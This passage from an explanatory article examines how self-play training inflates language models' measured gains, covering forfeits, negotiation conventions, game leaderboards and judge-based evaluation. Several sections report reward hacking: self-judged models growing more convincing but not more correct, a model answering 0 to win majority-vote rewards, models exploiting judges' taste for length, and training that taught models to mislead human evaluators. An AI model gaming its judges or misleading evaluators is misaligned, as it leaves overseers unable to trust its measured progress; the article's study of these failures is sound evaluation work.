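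Leaving forfeited games out of the rating, as Cheng and colleagues did with games in which a player broke the rules, can create a different bias, because models make more illegal moves in difficult positions. In chess, for example, they often propose a move that leaves their king in check. Suppose a model wins 50 of 100 games and loses the other 50, including 20 by forfeit. Without the forfeits, its record is 50 wins in 80 games, or 62.5%, so it looks 89 points stronger than its opponent. It is safer to publish each version's forfeit rate and calculate the rating both with and without those games.

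Developers can also teach a model the rules before self-play begins, which makes the first self-play version a fairer baseline. Cheng and colleagues did this through imitation, and *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts with training on example interactions.

### Private conventions in negotiation

In negotiation games, two copies of a model can come to rely on habits of speech that outsiders don't share. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested how well negotiation skills carry over to human partners. They trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, in which two players chat about how to divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Both get nothing unless their final proposals match.

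In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and Liao and colleagues then trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores. Each player keeps its own points in the semi-competitive game, while both receive the total in the cooperative game. A division is efficient if neither player could get more without the other getting less.

| Game and measure | With itself | With humans | Ratio of gains |
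|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, score | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Cooperative, score | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Semi-competitive, games with agreement | 6.8% to 96.4% | 13.3% to 76.5% | 1.4 |
| Cooperative, games with agreement | 6.8% to 91.0% | 32.7% to 64.0% | 2.7 |
| Cooperative, efficient divisions | 5.8% to 89.6% | 16.3% to 38.0% | 3.9 |

These ratios resemble inflation factors, but they compare game scores and percentages instead of Elo points, and the partner was the current model instead of a past version. Humans also helped the untrained model in the cooperative game, which left less room for improvement, and their mistakes caused some of the missing agreements. The ratios are consistent with the idea of private conventions but don't prove it.

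Liao and colleagues summarize the same scores as 14- to 17-fold improvements in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold improvements with humans. These multiples make the difference look far larger than it is because the starting scores were tiny. By the end, the cooperative model's best scores with itself and with humans were only half a point apart.

Self-play scores can also fail to reflect a decline in play with humans. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 first learned from semi-competitive games played by GPT-4 and then trained by self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its self-play score barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with humans fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

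In a strictly competitive version of the game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average self-play score is always zero and, like a 50% win rate, can't measure progress. The model learned to reach agreements with itself more often, but when Liao and colleagues had it play 100 games against GPT-4 after each training round, they found no improvement.

### Sensitivity to prompts

A language model's strength also depends on how the prompt presents the game. The self-play model is trained on the same prompt template tens of thousands of times, while an outside model may never have encountered it. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from training on that template and disappear when the wording changes.

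To check whether a new version's lead depends on the prompt's wording, a developer can reword the prompt in several ways and repeat both versions' matches with each rewording. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes a more demanding variant that translates games into other languages without changing the rules, legal moves or rewards. If the lead shrinks, some of it depended on the original wording.

### TextArena and its frozen offshoot

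TextArena, the library that supplied SPIRAL's games, also runs a public ladder where models play each other and humans. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 57 games and 283 rated models. The ladder uses TrueSkill, a rating system that can handle teams and games with more than two players. For each player, it stores a skill estimate, which starts at 25, and an uncertainty, which starts at 8.3. The estimate changes most after surprising results.

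TrueSkill points aren't Elo points, so a gain on this ladder can't be used directly to calculate an inflation factor. The pool also changes as people submit new models. All human players share one entry called "Humanity", whose strength depends on who is playing. Guertler and colleagues add that the results reflect how well models understand the rules and format as well as how well they play. Some models, for example, reveal their own cards.

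*MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a competition that used TextArena, shows how errors can distort a ranking. The 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. In Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, a few models made so many errors that agents' ranks partly reflected how well they survived other players' mistakes. Colonel Blotto and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the two games with few errors, had results that were easier to interpret.

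The organisers froze all submissions and reset the ratings before the final stage. They have since released a fixed set of highly ranked agents with low error rates, which anyone can use to rate a new agent offline. This set is well suited to measuring an inflation factor because a developer can test an early and a late version against the same opponents. But the agents all come from the division for models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so a much stronger model may soon beat them nearly every time.

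### Kaggle Game Arena

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports how leading commercial models compare on Kaggle Game Arena in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each colour. The paper fits all the models' Elo ratings jointly and sets the lowest at 0. The prompt doesn't list the legal moves, and a model loses if it makes four illegal attempts in a row.

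The ratings ran from 0 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1,325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with 95% margins of roughly 100 points for the top models, so Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at 1,297, is not clearly weaker than the leader. Lower-rated models generally made more illegal moves. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. Retries prevent many forfeits but also affect the rating, so both versions in a comparison need the same retry limit.

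All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament from 20 common openings. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests it didn't depend much on one familiar opening. The choice of game affected the ranking far more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in chess but came eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 came first.

The poker matches use 20,000 hands per pair and deal each set of cards twice with the seats swapped, which reduces the effect of luck. A model's average result still depends on its opponents. Grok 4 finished third, mainly through large wins against weak players, but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. A self-play model that learns to exploit weak opponents could rise in such a ranking without improving against strong ones.

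The Werewolf results contained no cycles across all 31,472 games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average. Cycles in a small set of results may therefore be noise rather than evidence of non-transitivity.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite as a limitation that companies retire old models and release new ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a fixed opponent. SPIRAL's Gemini opponents ran on outside servers, so nobody can repeat those matches once the service ends. An open model is a safer anchor because the developer can keep its weights, along with the prompt, the sampling settings and the program that checks the moves.

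## Language models whose contests are decided by a judge

A program can decide who won a hand of Kuhn poker, but it can't reliably decide which of two cover letters is better. For open-ended tasks like this, developers use a judge, which is a model or person that picks the better of two answers or scores each one. In self-play, the judge is often the model being trained.

When a judge decides the contests, a rising score can mislead in two ways. The new version may have improved only against its own past versions, as in Go and chess, or it may score better only with the judge used to train it. Checking for both errors requires an outside opponent and a judge that wasn't used in training, since changing only one can leave an error undetected.

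### A two-by-two test

The developer measures the gain from an early version to a late one four times, once for each combination of opponent and judge. The opponent is either the early version or an outside model. The judge is either the one used in training or a held-out one (another model, or people, whose verdicts played no part in training). Against the early version, the gain is the late version's lead in a direct match. Against an outside model, it is the late version's lead minus the early version's lead.

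The Elo gains in this table are invented:

| Pattern | Past version, training judge | Past version, held-out judge | Outside model, training judge | Outside model, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain carries over | 300 | 290 | 295 | 285 |
| Gain mostly against past versions | 300 | 290 | 90 | 80 |
| Gain mostly in the training judge's eyes | 300 | 80 | 290 | 75 |
| Both errors | 300 | 150 | 140 | 70 |
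| Errors that occur only together | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the fourth row, the inflation factor is 300/70, or 4.3. Changing the judge accounts for a factor of 2, and changing the opponent accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1.

The last row doesn't split this way. Suppose the late version is truly 100 points better than the early one and also writes longer answers, and the training judge gives the longer answer a 200-point bonus. The late version then rates 300 points above the early one. If the outside model writes longer answers than either version, it gets the bonus in both matches and the measured gain is 100, the same as with a held-out judge that ignores length. But if the outside model's answers are longer than the early version's and shorter than the late version's, the measured gain with the training judge is 500. Adding an outside opponent without changing the judge can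 therefore overstate the gain even more.

This example also shows how the opponent can matter when neither model sees the other's answer. In Go, an old version can lose by falling for a trap its opponent sets, but here the opponent affects the result only through the judge's comparison.

A gain may be smaller with the held-out judge because that judge is less consistent, even if the training judge was unbiased. Suppose a model has a 300-point lead, which corresponds to a score of 85%. If the judge picks at random in 40% of comparisons, the score falls to 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%, or a lead of about 155 points. Before concluding that the training judge was biased, the developer should show each judge the same pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and check how often its verdicts agree.

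The test takes fairly little compute because both judges can use the same stored answers. The early version, the late version and the outside model each answer the same prompts once, and each of the two judges then compares the answers in all three pairings. With 400 prompts and near-even matches, the standard error is about 17 Elo points for a direct match and about 25 for a gain measured against the outside model.

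### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of a model judging its own answers in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,775 examples of how to score answers, which produced version M1. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt and used 3,964 pairs to train M2 to prefer the higher-scored answer. They then repeated the process, with M2 writing and scoring the answers, and used 6,942 pairs to train M3.

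GPT-4 compared the versions on 256 test prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if its two verdicts disagreed. With half a point for a tie, the results convert to Elo as follows:

| Match | Wins / ties / losses | Score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% / 32.8% / 11.7% | 71.9% | 163 |
| M3 against M2 | 47.7% / 39.8% / 12.5% | 67.6% | 128 |
| M3 against M1 | 68.8% / 22.7% / 8.6% | 80.1% | 242 |

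Adding the gains from M1 to M2 (163 points) and from M2 to M3 (128 points) gives 291 points, compared with 242 in the direct match between M1 and M3. The difference of 49 has a standard error of about 33, so it could be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. M1 won 9.94% of the time, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. Those rates put them 383, 296 and 236 Elo points behind GPT-4 Turbo, so the outside gain from M1 to M3 is 147 points. The inflation factor is therefore 2.0 for the chain, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 2.9, and 1.6 for the direct match.

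How ties are counted has a large effect on these factors. If ties were left out, the chain would total 503 points and the factor would be 3.4. Counting a tie as half a point for each model is fairer if the benchmark shows GPT-4 each pair in a single random order, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order would then favour each model half the time, giving each half a point on average.

The prompts also differ, so part of the gap between 291 and 147 may come from the prompts rather than the opponent. Ruling this out would require having GPT-4 Turbo answer the same 256 prompts.

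GPT-4 judged both sets of comparisons, so a change of judge can't explain the gap. It may favor the style of GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, but a constant bias would lower the scores of M1 and M3 by the same number of points and leave the gain between them unchanged. The bias would distort the gain only if training had moved M3's style closer to GPT-4 Turbo's or further from it.

In the two-by-two test, GPT-4 counts as a held-out judge, because M1 and M2 supplied the training scores. Yuan and colleagues report no matches with M1 or M2 as referee, so that half of the test is missing. They do report a second held-out judge, however. In a blind test on 50 prompts, they compared each version themselves with a baseline trained only on the human-written answers:

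| Judge | M1's score against the baseline | M3's score against the baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 256 prompts | 49.8% | 76.4% | 205 |
| People, 50 prompts | 41% | 74% | 245 |

The human result has a standard error of about 65 points, so the two gains are compatible. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have greatly exaggerated the improvement compared with people. But this baseline is closely related to M1, so the comparison tests only the judge.

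Both judges may also have rewarded length. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues note that this may have affected the comparisons. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a length control. Over four rounds, the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.6% to 35.4%, a gain of 109 Elo points, while its answers grew by only 6%. Self-rewarding can therefore produce a gain on an outside benchmark without much longer answers, but this doesn't show how much of M3's gain came from length.

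The model did not improve similarly on tests with checkable answers. From M1 to M3, its score fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at 69%. Yuan and colleagues argue that their training prompts had little to do with these skills. That is reasonable, but it means the 291 points measure improvement at answering everyday requests and shouldn't be read as a gain in general ability.

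*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces another method, SPIN, which uses the model's previous version as its opponent during training. The model learns to distinguish human-written answers from that version's answers and to move towards the human ones. Training settles only when the model's answers match the human data, so the quality of that data limits how good the model can become. Accuracy at telling the two apart doesn't measure progress, because that accuracy should fall towards chance as the model improves.

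### When other judges share the error

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tracked a self-play loop with an internal and an outside score. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without access to the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou restricted the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, and neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results.

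Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou then gave the answers to other models. The next table covers one of the three runs. The overall acceptance rates are approximate, calculated from Zhou's figures for right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Apparent gain |
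|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% to 91% | 72% to 92% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% to 77% | 65% to 80% | 15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% to 92% | 81% to 93% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% to 57% | 54% to 58% | 5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 44% to 55% | 50% to 57% | 7 points |

Every held-out judge would have reported an improvement that didn't exist. Judges from other model families would have reported a smaller one than the larger Qwen model, so a held-out judge should at least come from a different family. But even the unanimous panel was wrong, because its members accept many of the same wrong answers, much as KataGo shares a weakness with ELF and Leela Zero.

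When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards, not the training method.

The amount of room for this error depends on the model's accuracy:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

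The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the judge can mistakenly accept only wrong answers. When the model's accuracy before training was 21%, the limit was 79 percentage points and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap reached only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was right 89% of the time, self-play produced no inflation. The risk of inflation is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

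When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs without a matching rise in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation, so a developer who tests only one run could miss the problem.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On a sample of 128 problems, a judge told only to rework each problem accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the two answers. On programming problems, where the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first made its gap slightly larger.

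Other studies find fewer problems with judges. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), models learn to predict the score a judge will give their answers, and the gains in answer quality persist when held-out judges score the answers. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model learned almost as well when it judged its own answers as when much larger models judged them. These results are compatible with Zhou's because the size of the error depends on the task and on how often the model is wrong.

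A held-out judge can also test whether self-play itself helped. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared a model trained against an adversary with a control trained without the competition. A blinded judge preferred the self-play model 28 times and the control 29 times, with 9 ties. With a stronger adversary, the result was 32–32 with 2 ties. The first result has a 95% margin of nearly 80 Elo points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one.

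### Majority votes as the judge

A model can also judge its answers by taking a vote among them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. Training then treats the Solver's most common answer as correct.

If a share p of the ten answers agrees with the label, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

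reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree and zero when all ten do. The Solver then trains only on questions where three to seven answers agree. These rules keep the Solver's agreement rate near 50% however good it becomes, so this rate can't measure progress, just as a model's win rate against its current self can't. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to the same loop but still selects questions of medium difficulty, so its success rates from different rounds aren't comparable either.

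Huang and colleagues therefore rely on outside tests. On seven maths benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.9. But the 4-billion-parameter model declined after three rounds of improvement, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after the first round.

Falling label accuracy is a likely cause, because harder questions make the majority less likely to be right. In an invented example, the Solver gives nine answers to each question, and whenever it is wrong it makes the same mistake:

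| Chance that one answer is right | Labels that are right | Average agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 66% |
| 45% | 38% | 64% |

Label accuracy almost halves while agreement barely changes, so the internal score doesn't reveal the decline. In experiments for *Co-rewarding* (2025), training on majority votes sharply reduced the accuracy of those votes. A variant that also used rephrased questions kept its voting accuracy stable.

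*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps on science questions, a Qwen model correctly solved a problem about a sugar solution but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same for a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the maximum reward.

According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority voting should still provide a useful signal as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the votes across a batch of questions have a shared component. Scattered errors may largely cancel out, while a habit such as answering 0 pushes every update in the same direction. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), where training also uses some labelled data, label accuracy rises from round to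 round. So a developer who trains on votes should regularly check a sample of the labels against known answers.

### Judges that change during training

If the judge learns alongside the model, a score of 0.8 may mean something different a week later. *What Is Missing* (2026) calls this a moving judge and hypothesizes that its shifting standards could make training unstable. *SCOPE* (2026) avoids shifting standards by keeping the judge fixed at the starting model.

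A judge that changes during training doesn't necessarily get worse. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3, but the model had first trained on examples of good judging. In a second series without those examples, most scores converged to 4 out of 5, which left only 541 and 429 usable training pairs. A judge's reward can also be independent of its accuracy. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) gives its judge full marks for writing exactly one readable score.

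In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train language models without a judge. They argue that a judge limits what a model can learn and encourages it to exploit the judge's preference for certain formats or long answers. In their method, one model writes questions with hints, and a second learns to prefer the answers it wrote with a hint to those it wrote without one. The reported gain on AlpacaEval is 3.74 percentage points.

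*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of a judge that changes during training. The judge trains on pairs of answers for which the researchers assume in advance which is better, rather than on its own verdicts. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer questions. In the other, an answer that the models assembled from smaller steps should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

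Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. Its judgments matched the first kind of label 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the questions became harder. They matched the second kind only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those early labels were probably wrong. The match rate for the second kind passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%.

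After ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, the outside scores were:

| Version | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Trained with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Trained with a moving judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen-judge run levelled off after about three rounds, while the other run kept improving. The frozen-judge run still achieved 82% of the gain on checkable tests and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones. R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked after two rounds when Chu and colleagues ran them. They chose each method's stopping point using the same benchmarks they report, which may slightly inflate the scores of all the trained models.

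These outside tests measure J-Zero's progress, but its internal scores can't, because each round has a different judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first judge gives the first version an average score of 0.50 and the fifth judge gives the fifth version the same. The training log would show no progress, even though the first judge might give the fifth version 0.80 and the fifth judge might give the first version 0.45. A developer can only find this out by saving every judge and every version's answers, then having one judge score them all. If several judges rank the versions in the same order, the gain doesn't depend on any one of them.

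*DRACO* (2026) uses a similar replay to compare judges. The method normally uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, and the replay tests what would change if the model in training did the judging. The study sent the original run's judging requests, word for word, to the model's own earlier checkpoints, because two separate training runs would have produced different models as well as different verdicts. The model was good at only one of the judge's three jobs.

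### Checkable answers and public leaderboards

Developers who train a model with a judge can still measure its progress without one on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers and code with tests. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares a base model with two trained versions, one rewarded by running its code and the other by a strong AI judge. It concludes that a syntax check, which takes little compute, would have revealed a failure that did not show in the judge's score if the two had been used together.

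But a checkable test covers only part of what people want from an answer. M3 got slightly worse at school maths while people increasingly preferred its answers to everyday requests, and these results don't contradict each other. A developer who cares about advice or creative writing still needs a judge.

Public preference leaderboards can supply both outside opponents and judges that weren't used in training. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The opponents come from many companies and thousands of people vote, so a model is unlikely to do well just because it beats its past versions or pleases the judge used in its training.

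But voters are biased too. Zhou cites earlier research showing that both people and preference models favoured convincing answers over correct ones, and that training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. If the training judge also favours confident writing, a leaderboard will reward the same mistakes. Visitors also choose the prompts, which may not resemble the developer's own tasks, and ratings can shift as models join and leave, as CrazyStone's did on the Go server.

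Automatic leaderboards can also give different estimates of a model's improvement. From the base model to the final J-Zero version, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.2% to 28.6%, or about 310 Elo points. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge, it rose from 2.5% to 4.8%, or about 120 points. Elo figures based on win rates as low as 2.5% are uncertain, and the two benchmarks use different prompts and opponents, so developers should report each leaderboard's result separately.

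Selection can inflate a leaderboard rating too. If a company enters ten equally good variants, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes only the highest-rated one, that variant's rating will be about 10 points too high. As with a promotion gate, rating the chosen variant again on a fresh round of votes removes this excess.
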